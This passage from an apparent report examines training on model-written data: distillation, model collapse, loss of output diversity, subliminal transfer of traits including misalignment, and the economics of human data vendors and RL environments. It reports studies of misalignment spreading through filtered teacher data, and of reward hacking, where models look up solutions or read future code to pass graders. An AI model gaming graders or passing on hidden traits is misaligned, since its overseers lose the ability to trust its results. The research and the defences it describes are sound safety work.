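The broad mix made both models worse. Every example in it shows ChatGPT's style, but any given fact appears in few examples or none. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA without imitation training did so 13% of the time and the imitator 81%. A second answer from ChatGPT was a list 83% of the time. Asked how one method of reinforcement learning improves on another, the imitator reproduced ChatGPT's layout of overview, list and summary but got the content completely wrong. Crowdworkers without specialist knowledge can easily miss such errors, and GPT-4's judgements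 followed the same pattern as theirs.

More imitation data hardly changed the ratings, but a larger base model improved them, so Gudibande and colleagues advised open developers to build better base models. Their table also supports a more hopeful conclusion, because a small set of examples aimed at one kind of question closed more than half of the gap between the 13-billion-parameter model and ChatGPT.

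Developers of reasoning models have since taken that narrower route on a much larger scale. The Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter base model of Olmo 3 on about 2.3 million worked solutions from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that the base model solved 56% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems in one attempt, while the fine-tuned model solved 92%. A program checks the final number, so a change in style can't explain the gain. But the base model found the right answer to at least 94% of the problems when given 16 attempts at each, so on this test distillation mainly made the model more reliable at solving problems it could already solve.

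The conditions had changed as well. According to Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, the reasoning dataset OpenThoughts 3 has about 10 billion tokens, nearly 70 times as many as the largest dataset in the imitation study. Base models had also been trained on several times as much text. A worked solution shows a procedure that a student model can use on other problems, whereas learning one fact from Wikipedia gives it little help with another. Distillation of reasoning has overturned the claim that imitation can't improve problem solving, but it gives no reason to think that training on general chat answers will make a student model better informed.

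### How rare cases disappear

A model trained on another model's text sees only what that model happened to write. Suppose that $k$ of the $M$ examples in a dataset describe some rare case, and that a model learns all the frequencies perfectly. If it then writes $M$ new examples, the chance that none of them describes the case is

$$\left(1 - \frac{k}{M}\right)^M \approx e^{-k}$$

For a case with one example, that is 37%. The expected number of examples stays at $k$, but zero is permanent, because the next model never sees the case at all. If each new dataset replaces the previous one, the chance that the case has vanished grows as follows:

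| Examples in the original data | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 3 | 5% | 39% | 60% |
| 10 | Under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | About 0% | About 0% | About 0% |

A case with 10 examples has a 50% chance of vanishing within about 27 generations, and one with 100 examples lasts roughly ten times as long. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) likewise found that the time to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text.

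Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied the effect in a real language model. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for the whole dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Perplexity on the original test text, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, rose from 20 to 28. Later models wrote more of what the first model considered likely, along with some text it would never have produced. When each generation kept a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. The program that generated the text searched for highly probable continuations, so rare wording probably disappeared faster than in the calculation above.

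The main objection is that new text usually joins the old text instead of replacing it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained sequences of small language models on children's stories in both ways. The error on test stories rose with each generation when synthetic stories replaced the earlier ones, and stayed level or fell when they were added. In a simplified linear model, the error after $n$ generations is proportional to $n$ with replacement. With accumulation, its upper bound is proportional to

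$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

After ten generations, the two figures are 10 and 1.55. A dataset that grows just as fast but contains only the latest model's text still gets worse without limit, though more slowly, so size alone does not explain the protection. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping a fixed reference set but does not test whether people have to write it.

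Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, reached a compatible result with a statistical model. In their model, training only on synthetic data always leads to collapse, but training on a mixture can avoid it if the synthetic share is small enough. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, counted eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers and argued that the most catastrophic forecasts assume developers delete their old data. They still regard the loss of rare cases as a real threat. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation study, so the two replies are not independent. According to Lambert, developers now largely avoid collapse by mixing in human data, using varied teachers and filtering strictly.

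### Sameness after a single round of training

Instruction data rarely passes through ten generations, so the effect of a single generation matters more. Karouzos and colleagues had each version of Olmo 3 answer every prompt 16 times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows each stage's effect on this variety as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over 15 tasks.

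| Stage | Reasoning version | General chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| Preference training | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety remaining | 38 | 34 |

Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93%. The reasoning version learned from only two teachers, while the chat version's data came from several sources, including three generations of GPT models. This may be why the chat version lost less from fine-tuning, but its training also started from the fine-tuned reasoning model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

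Some of this loss is welcome, because wrong answers add to variety. When the researchers looked at correct answers alone, 38% of the drop remained on the coding test MBPP and 83% on IFEval, which tests instruction following. For stories, the 16 attempts contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct ones before post-training and about 2.6 after it, yet a model judge preferred the stories written after post-training more than 97% of the time. The vocabulary often became more varied as the content became more alike, so counting different words would not have revealed the problem.

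Cheap data can worsen the loss of variety. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found that variety fell as they added fine-tuning examples. Larger models were more varied than small ones before fine-tuning, but less varied after it. The same could happen with human-written answers if their subjects were narrow enough. Their remedy is to label the base model's training documents by topic and similar features, then fine-tune without changing how the model chooses those labels. This reduced the loss of variety sixfold, but it has to begin with the base model's training, which a developer who downloads a finished model can't redo.

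Different companies' models may also be converging. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to requests such as "Write a metaphor about time". On a similarity scale where answers to unrelated requests score 0.1 to 0.2, answers from pairs of different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82. Jiang and colleagues list training on shared synthetic data as one possible cause, but they could not test this because developers do not disclose their training data.

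Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to unrelated requests are too easy a baseline, since any two answers to the same request will share much. Some excess similarity remained in their stricter comparison. They also dispute the claim that the metaphors fall into just two groups, and they found that different prompting reliably produced more varied answers. They leave open whether the effect is real. The measurements within one family of models are therefore stronger evidence than the resemblance between families.

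### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the main experiment. Cloud's team told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out any reference to the trait, then fine-tuned another copy of the same model on the numbers. This copy chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. A misaligned teacher passed on its misalignment in the same way, even when the filter also removed numbers with negative associations.

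A simplified calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose the teacher's weights are those of the base model plus a small change $\delta$, and the student starts from the same base model. On any prompt, their outputs differ by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to the weights. One small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J \delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The part of that step in the direction of $\delta$ is proportional to

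$$\delta^\top J^\top J \delta = \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

This can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompt is about. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind, but it covers one small step and the weights as a whole, so it doesn't guarantee that a given trait will appear. It also depends on the shared starting point, because the same change $\delta$ would have a different effect on another model's weights.

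Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that instructing a teacher model to love an animal acts much like adding a fixed vector to its internal activity, and that a student trained on numbers the teacher writes learns a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher as it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared. OLMo's vectors did not help it predict numbers written by a biased Qwen model, which would explain why the trait doesn't pass between the two models.

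Filtering fails because the trait lies in small statistical differences between choices that all look acceptable. Gisler and colleagues tested this with ordinary sentences. They had a teacher model with a preference for dolphins paraphrase statements faithfully, including one that called dolphins "vicious bullies". One model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a second rejected only 1–2% of what remained. Student models trained on the paraphrases of negative statements about dolphins still preferred dolphins 18.1 points more often than students of a neutral teacher, nearly the same as with sentences on unrelated subjects (19.1). The effect varied by animal, with 11.1 points for eagles, about 2 for wolves and no significant change for owls.

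Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that misalignment passed to the student more strongly through on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text, than through ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. For a given teacher, the choice of prompts affected how much misalignment the student acquired, but the teacher determined the kinds of task where it appeared most.

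There is good evidence that the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices to add to them. When they trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared. It also depended on the system prompt, the instruction at the start of a conversation. In one setting, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt it was trained with and 12.9% without a system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank methods such as LoRA. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether LoRA also explains the results with its models.

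Training can change a model lastingly even when the resulting behaviour is fragile. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three chains of models on filtered numbers, each model learning from the one before. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer, their first students in 55.6%, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. Without the system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but measurements of its internal activity still showed a shift towards the owl-loving teachers on every prompt. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three starting teachers because much of their output passed the filter, so the rates may not be typical.

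A different base model is not a complete safeguard either. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method in which a program selects existing preference data that agrees with a biased teacher, so the teacher writes nothing. Vo and colleagues cite work by the method's inventors showing that ordinary language can carry a trait between different architectures. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often acquire a related trait, so testing only for the teacher's own trait may miss something.

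A developer who doesn't know which trait to look for can examine the weights. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) have one teacher model write several datasets on different tasks and fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each. They then look for a change of about the same size in every copy. Suppose three copies moved by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 in one direction, and by 2, 8 and 5 in another. The second movement has the larger average, but dividing each average by its variance gives 150 for the first and 0.8 for the second. The first is more likely to be a trait passed on by the teacher, because a useful skill would change the copies by different amounts depending on how much each task required it.

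The method found the animal preferences without any prior information about them, and removing the direction it found suppressed them with almost no effect on the tasks. But it always returns some direction, so a person still has to amplify that direction and see how the model's answers change. The method also needs a fine-tuning run for each dataset, and nobody has shown that it works as well for misalignment as for animal preferences.

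### Mistakes and refusals

A student model copies its teacher's false statements, but training on true statements can cause errors too. Gudibande and colleagues cite John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who argues that training a student to repeat facts it hasn't already learned teaches it to guess. Experiments by Ren and colleagues suggest the same. Filtering out every false statement would not solve this problem.

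Student models easily learn refusals too. ChatGPT often declines questionable requests, and as the imitators trained on more of its answers, they learned to decline similarly and produced less toxic text. Their developers benefited from part of OpenAI's safety work without labelling anything. A student will also pick up its teacher's needless refusals. Refusals are easy to find because they use stock phrases, but deleting them all also removes the examples of when to refuse.

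Askin and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad answers in a single field, such as medical advice, and the models then gave harmful answers in other fields, especially when the type of task was the same. Fine-tuning on good answers from almost any field reversed the damage. The harmful training sets contained only bad answers, so errors scattered through an otherwise sound dataset may not cause the same harm.

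How much a filter achieves depends on whether its errors are independent of the teacher's. If a share $e$ of the answers is false, and a checker catches a share $c$ of those while wrongly rejecting a share $r$ of the good ones, the share of false answers that remains is

$$e' = \frac{e(1-c)}{e(1-c) + (1-e)(1-r)}$$

If 20% of answers are false, a checker that catches 80% of them and rejects 10% of the good ones leaves a set in which 5.3% are false. A second checker with the same rates but independent errors would reduce this to 1.2%. If it missed the same false answers as the first, the share would rise to 5.8%, because it would still reject good ones. A model that checks its own family's work, with any biases it has as a judge, may be close to this last case. A teacher from another family is a better check, though its training data may contain some of the same errors.

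### What more checking can fix

Fluent but wrong answers raise the cost of checking most, because they require a more expensive checker. Gudibande and colleagues paid crowdworkers about $15 an hour to compare model answers, and concluded that such comparisons would increasingly need specialists and harder prompts. Some professionals now earn $150 an hour for this work, about ten times as much. The increase mainly affects subjects such as medicine and law, where no program can test the answer.

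A developer can't detect a loss of variety by checking one example at a time, since each answer may be good on its own. The developer has to compare many answers at once, which software can do cheaply, and then find text from other people or other teachers to restore variety. Stricter filtering could reduce variety further if the filter tends to discard unusual answers.

Developers can't remove a hidden trait by reading the data, however much they spend on it. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote each example and testing that model directly. Choosing a teacher with a different base model from the student's would avoid most of the known risk. But when developers merge specialists trained from one general model, the teachers and the student share a base, so the teachers need at least as much checking as the data.

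## What developers report about their training data and pay for human work

While building its open chatbot Llama 2-Chat, Meta found that its own model could often match the answers it was paying people to write. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team started with public instruction data, then set aside millions of those examples in favour of a much smaller set from paid annotators. The same person wrote both the request and the answer, for instance a poem with one line for each of the first ten chemical elements. Results improved notably with the smaller set, although data from different vendors produced markedly different models.

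To check the quality of this set, Meta compared the human answers in 180 examples with answers from the model it had trained on the set. To its researchers' surprise, the model's answers were often as good. Meta gives no win rate, and a sample of 180 would leave a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the check was rough. Meta also found that tens of thousands of demonstrations were enough for a good chatbot. It stopped at 27,540 and put more of its annotation effort into comparisons.

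### Why Meta kept paying for comparisons

For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model, and rated how much better the chosen answer was on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons, about 51 for every demonstration. They would cost between \$1.4 million and \$14 million at \$1 to \$10 each, roughly the range Lambert gives for human preference labels in 2026.

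GPT-4 was already available as a judge, but it was worse than Meta's own reward models at predicting what Meta's annotators would choose. It agreed with them on 58.6% of the helpfulness comparisons and 58.1% of the safety ones, while the reward models, which had learned from the annotators' other comparisons, agreed on 63.2% and 64.5%. GPT-4 was at a disadvantage because its prompt only asked for the best answer and did not include Meta's guidelines. All the figures are low partly because many pairs were close. Meta's helpfulness model agreed with the annotators 80.7% of the time when they had marked one answer as significantly better, and 54.7% when the difference was negligible. Its accuracy was still rising as new batches arrived, so more human comparisons would probably have improved it further.

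Meta also had to keep buying new comparisons. A reward model becomes less accurate once the chatbot's answers differ from those in the reward model's training data, so annotators compared answers from the latest version before each new round of training. Old comparisons may be of little use to anyone else. In his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert recalls that his former team at the AI company Hugging Face tried to reuse one model's preference data for another, on a small paid contract, and failed.

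Meanwhile, Meta replaced human-written demonstrations with answers generated by the model. The largest version of Llama 2-Chat wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model trained on human comparisons scored them, and Meta fine-tuned the largest version on the best one. Meta also trained the smaller versions on these selected answers. One version trained only on answers from the previous round got worse at writing rhymes, and Meta corrected this by bringing back the best answers from all earlier rounds.

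### Who wrote the data for later models

In 2024, Lambert compared the reports that Meta, Nvidia and Apple had published on their newest models and found that all three had models write most of the demonstrations, used people mainly to compare answers, and repeated the cycle several times. Llama 3.1 went through six rounds of preference training, Llama 2 five and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B four. Thomas Scialom, who led alignment for Llama 3, said he would spend "100%" of his alignment data budget on preferences. Lambert guessed from Llama 2's figures and industry rumours that Meta had spent \$10–20 million or more on preference data for the final model alone.

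Nvidia also replaced much of the human preference data with synthetic data. Lambert wrote that few people considered Nemotron as strong a fine-tuned model as Llama 3.1. This is weak evidence for the value of human comparisons, because the two models differ in many other ways. Apple used both human and synthetic data, and replaced human demonstrations with model-written answers in some subjects.

| Model | Demonstrations | Feedback on answers |
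|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | About 13,000, from people | People ranked answers to 33,000 prompts |
| Llama 2-Chat, 2023 | 27,540 from people, then selected model answers | 1.4 million comparisons by people |
| Llama 3.1, 2024 | Mostly from models | Six rounds of comparisons by people |
| Tülu 3, 2024 | About a million, mostly from models | About a million preference pairs, then checkable tasks |
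| Olmo 3, reasoning version, 2025 | About 2.3 million solutions from two teacher models | Preference pairs, then reinforcement learning |

Reasoning models also reduced the need for human judges. DeepSeek-R1 went through long reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, so this training didn't need people to write or rank answers. Among models from 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Pro learned partly from the scores of specialist models, and Cursor's Composer 2.5 learned partly from hints that a judging model inserted.

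Nearly all of a dataset's cost can be human labour even when almost all of its examples are synthetic, so counting examples can give the wrong idea of where the money goes. Suppose a developer buys a million synthetic examples at about a cent each and 10,000 demonstrations of professional tasks at \$270 each (six hours' work at \$45 an hour). People would then have written 1% of the examples and received more than 99% of the money.

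Developers of closed models disclose less about their data. Touvron and colleagues complained that the alignment of products such as ChatGPT and Claude was often not transparent or easy to reproduce. Lambert describes the human datasets of that period as costly and closely guarded, and knew of only one public example, Hugging Face's No Robots. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published experiments and long written rules for their models, but these don't show how many examples people wrote for a current model or what they were paid. The companies that sell the human work are a less direct but more informative source.

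### What the data companies earn

In July 2026, The Information reported on financial documents from Mercor, the data company whose contractors had described shrinking time limits. Mercor had gross revenue of \$614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that make general-purpose AI models. It has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

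The half-year figure was 70% higher than revenue for the whole of 2025, which implies about \$360 million for that year. A Chinese retelling, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* ("The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic") (茄子, 2026), wrongly describes the 70% as growth over the same months a year earlier. If 2025's revenue had come in evenly, that growth would be about 240%.

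That article and 周 (2026), in *揭秘Mercor* ("Inside Mercor"), both report that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. They count as one source because both draw on the same reporting by The Information. *Mercor*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, gives a similar range of 60–70%. Revenue here means gross revenue, which is everything customers pay, including the part that Mercor passes on.

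On these figures, model developers paid Mercor about \$560 million in six months, and contractors received about \$410 million from all its customers. Sacra cites an earlier company figure that contractors earned more than \$85 an hour on average. At \$85 an hour, \$410 million pays for roughly 4.8 million hours of work, or 2,700 working years. Ten thousand professional demonstrations would take about 60,000 hours under a tight time limit, so the same money would pay for the labour in about 80 such datasets.

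Annualised figures, which scale up a short recent period to a full year, are larger. *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that Mercor put its annual recurring revenue at \$2 billion, and Sacra estimates \$3 billion for the end of October. Sacra's annualised figure for the end of 2025 is \$760 million. Steady percentage growth from there to \$2 billion in June would have produced about \$690 million in the half-year, more than the documents show. Either most of the growth came late in that period or the annualised figures slightly overstate Mercor's revenue.

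The share that goes to people is already falling. According to 茄子, Mercor's gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and the company forecasts 56% by 2030. If contractors' pay is nearly all of the remaining cost, their share of each dollar of revenue would fall from 73 cents in 2025 to at most 44 cents in 2030. Revenue could then grow by two-thirds without contractors earning more in total.

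Mercor's two best-known competitors are Surge AI and Scale AI. SiliconANGLE (2025) relays a Reuters report, based on anonymous sources, about Surge's first attempt to raise outside capital. Scale disclosed its revenue directly to Forbes, as reported in *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell \$14 Billion Deal* (2026).

| Company | Period | Revenue | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
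| Mercor | 2025 | About \$360 million | Calculated from the 70% increase |
| Mercor | First half of 2026 | \$614 million | Documents seen by The Information |
| Surge | Annual, by mid-2025 | Over \$1 billion | SiliconANGLE, on a Reuters report |
| Scale | 2024 | \$870 million | The company, to Forbes |
| Scale | 2025 | Just under \$1 billion | The company, to Forbes |

*Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) puts Surge's 2025 revenue at \$1.4 billion. This figure is harder to check than the others because Surge is privately held and had never raised outside capital before 2025. With Moreau's figure, the three companies' combined revenue for 2025 was about \$2.8 billion; with the lower Reuters figure, it was about \$2.4 billion.

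Not all of that paid for training data, because Scale also builds applications for companies and governments, including the US military. Its chief executive, Jason Droege, said in Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025) that each of its main lines of business was worth several hundred million dollars. *Scale's new CEO on life after the \$14.5 billion Meta deal* (Heath, 2026) reports that Scale reached a billion-dollar annual rate, while Scale AI (2026) mentions "over \$1B in new business", which may include contracts it has yet to fulfil. Treating either figure as a year's sales of human data would overstate the market.

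Scale's troubles may also explain part of Mercor's growth. Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025 and hired its founder. According to Axios, reports followed that large customers were pulling back. Scale, however, says its data business did best in the second half of that year. If some customers did move to Mercor, their spending would add to Mercor's growth without increasing total spending.

### Estimates of developers' total spending

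The companies' revenue doesn't include what developers pay the people they employ directly or smaller suppliers, so some reports try to estimate developers' spending instead. ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about \$1 billion on experts and training environments in 2025 and \$8 billion by 2030. The figures probably come from Palazzolo's article in The Information, *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Developing AI ‘Co-Workers’*.

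ForkLog mentions rumours that Anthropic would spend up to \$1 billion. According to Barber and Denain, who studied the market for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than \$1 billion over the following year. Both accounts describe plans and don't establish what Anthropic has paid.

PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict \$14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* describes an opposite forecast, in which OpenAI expects its spending on training data to fall from \$500 million a year. The two forecasts may cover different purchases, since "training data" can include licences for existing text. They may also date from different times, so neither is a good basis for inferring a trend.

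Even the larger estimates are small compared with what OpenAI spends on computing. TechSpot puts the company's research and development spending at \$7.81 billion in 2024 and \$19.18 billion in 2025, including \$10.59 billion paid to Microsoft in 2025. The planned \$1 billion would be about 5% of the 2025 total. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent \$3 billion on computing for training and \$1 billion on computing for research. People and engineering probably made up most of the cost of InstructGPT. OpenAI now pays far more for human work, but that work appears to be a much smaller share of its budget.

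### Simulated workplaces with automatic graders

Much of the new money goes to reinforcement-learning environments, which are programs where a model can act, for example by clicking buttons, running code or editing files. Each task consists of an instruction and a grader that scores the result. Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at companies that make or use environments. They give the example of a copy of Excel in which the model has to build a table of revenue by region, which the grader compares with a reference solution. In another example, the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom flat for certain dates in a copy of Airbnb. A single copy of an application can support hundreds of tasks. If no exact check is possible, a model grades the work against an expert-written rubric.

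| Purchase | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | \$200–\$2,000, rarely \$20,000 |
| Copy of a website | About \$20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About \$300,000 |
| Contract with one supplier | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive use | Four to five times the ordinary price |

These figures come from a small number of people, several of whom sell environments, but buyers and sellers gave the same range for tasks. One founder said finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. A researcher asked how a developer could make sure contractors were "not just using LLMs". Data companies already have this problem with written answers.

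Environments can also produce demonstrations. When a model solves a task, the developer can save the whole sequence of actions and use it for ordinary fine-tuning. A founder of one environment company said developers who lag behind the leaders are more interested in this, because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up and fine-tuning data is easy to add. Most purchases are still for reinforcement learning.

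A task costs more to use than to buy. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds environments, that a developer spends about \$2,400 on computing for each task during training. If a task costs $p$ to buy and $G$ to run, and a share $u$ of the tasks turn out to be useful, each useful task costs

$$c = \frac{p + G}{u}$$

If computing costs $G = 2{,}400$ dollars per task, \$200 tasks would cost \$5,200 per useful task if half were useful, and \$2,000 tasks would cost about \$4,900 if nine in ten were. The \$200 tasks are the better buy only if more than 53% of them are useful. This assumes that a bad task uses as much computing as a good one, but a developer who tests tasks first can discard some early. Mechanize also has an interest in persuading customers to pay for quality. Still, the comparison shows why a buyer with a huge computing budget might choose the more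 expensive expert.

A model may cheat on a task by looking up the solution online or by reading later versions of the code it is supposed to repair, which is known as reward hacking. Interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important measure of a task's quality, and one founder said that achieving it takes many rounds of revision.

A task's difficulty also has to suit the model. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, training has no better attempt to reinforce. Some buyers want a success rate of at least 2–3%. At 2%, the chance of at least one success is about 73% in 64 attempts and 92% in 128. If no attempt succeeds, the task may be impossible, so a second expert may have to check by solving it without seeing the answer. Tasks that people have written also become less useful as the model improves, and one person suggested dropping a task once the model solves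 it about 70% of the time.

### Human work moves to harder tasks

A developer that can buy a label from a model for a cent has little reason to pay a person a dollar for the same one. If models are steadily taking over the easier work, we would expect developers to stop buying human data once a model can match it, and the remaining human tasks to become harder and more expensive.

That has largely happened. Meta stopped buying demonstrations when its model could often match them. The contractors who spoke to ifeng had to find requests that the current model could not handle, and buyers of environments discard tasks that a model can already do well. Demand is moving from mathematics and simple coding towards office work. One interviewee told Barber and Denain that purchases of mathematics tasks might be shrinking. A founder attributed this to skill in mathematics carrying over less well to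 other work, rather than to models' mastery of the tasks.

The workforce has also become more specialised. According to *Feeding the machine*, Scale had built its business on hundreds of thousands of general labellers, but asked Mercor's founder for a thousand software engineers when its customers wanted to teach chatbots to code. OpenAI's GDPval, a test of professional work, contains more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, and many of the tasks take a person several hours. According to SemiAnalysis, the experts who helped create them had 14 years' experience on average.

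US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of building their models on the outputs of American ones, the cheapest source of good answers. Yet Osawa, in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and hopes to win Chinese developers as customers. This doesn't show that they will buy from Mercor, but the company apparently expects that copying another model's answers will not meet all of their needs.

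This account explains the change in people's work better than it explains the increase in spending. A developer could move its experts to harder tasks every year and keep the same budget. Spending rises only if developers also buy more tasks or pay more for each one.

### Whether cheaper training raises demand for human data

The large fall in price was for model-made data, and human rates have moved much less. Human data therefore doesn't fit the simplest form of the idea that when something becomes cheaper, people sometimes buy so much more of it that they spend more in total. Labelbox, another supplier, pays about a fifth of its contractors more than \$90 an hour, according to ForkLog. Some rates have fallen, and Katya's dropped by \$8 from a starting rate of \$45, but a cut of less than a fifth can't account for Mercor's growth.

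Cheap training may instead make each hour of expert work more useful. Once a doctor has written a rubric, a model can apply it to thousands of answers for very little money. Barber and Denain argue that developers who increase their computing without adding good tasks risk wasting much of it. If computing per task stays the same, doubling the computing requires doubling the number of tasks, so spending on experts should grow roughly in line with spending on processors. A billion dollars would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, and the computing for them, at \$2,400 per task, would cost \$1.2–12 billion.

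Barber and Denain put OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development in 2026 at about \$19 billion, roughly double the 2025 figure. Mercor's average monthly revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 3.4 times that of 2025. Growth in computing spending could account for a large part of this increase, and business won from Scale and a shift to more expensive tasks could account for some of the rest. But one company's revenue and one customer's budget aren't enough to determine how much each cause contributed.

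Cheaper training might also bring in customers who could not afford it before. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), Mercor's chief executive says that a business can take an open model and train it further with a fraction of the resources needed at the frontier. He adds that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve. Foody was announcing \$750 million of new investment that valued Mercor at \$20 billion, and the claim helps justify that valuation.

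Mercor's own accounts support the idea only modestly so far. In the first half of 2026, the same few developers of general-purpose models still did most of the buying, and other customers brought in about 9% of revenue, or some \$55 million. According to 茄子, Mercor expects these other customers' share to exceed two-thirds by 2030. If that happens, cheaper training will have increased demand for human work well beyond the AI companies.

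The Information has also questioned whether the boom will last. The startups that sell data and environments have little to protect them from competitors, and many of their contracts are small. Anthropic has tried many suppliers, and individual researchers often make their own agreements with them. Barber and Denain heard that developers were doing substantially more of the work with their own staff, partly to avoid suppliers' margins, so a fall in suppliers' revenue would not prove that developers needed fewer people.

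### Whether the money buys alignment

Most of the purchases Barber and Denain describe are meant to make models more capable. Customers want the models to repair software, file expense reports, update customer records and fill in spreadsheets. People in the industry tend to treat reinforcement learning from human feedback and Constitutional AI as a separate category, although both also use reinforcement learning, and different companies are often involved. Anthropic's work on blackmail also suggests this separation, since Claude wrote the small set of advice data that nearly ended the misbehaviour in the tests.

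The \$614 million therefore can't serve as an estimate of the cost of alignment in the narrow sense of making models honest and safe. The documents divide revenue by type of customer, not by purpose, so spending on safety could be falling while Mercor's revenue triples, or rising just as fast. An expert's rubric for medical advice may also serve both safety and other purposes.

The broader meaning of alignment, making a model behave as its developers intend, is harder to separate from capability. Contractors taught InstructGPT to write a story when asked for one, and its developers called that alignment. By the same standard, teaching a model to fill in a spreadsheet as its user wanted would also be alignment, and most of Mercor's revenue would count toward the cost of alignment.

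Graders belong to both categories even under the narrow definition. If a grader accepts a program that only appears to work, training rewards the model for deceiving whoever checks it. An expert who closes that loophole makes the model better at programming and removes a reward for cheating, and the developer pays once for both in the price of the task.
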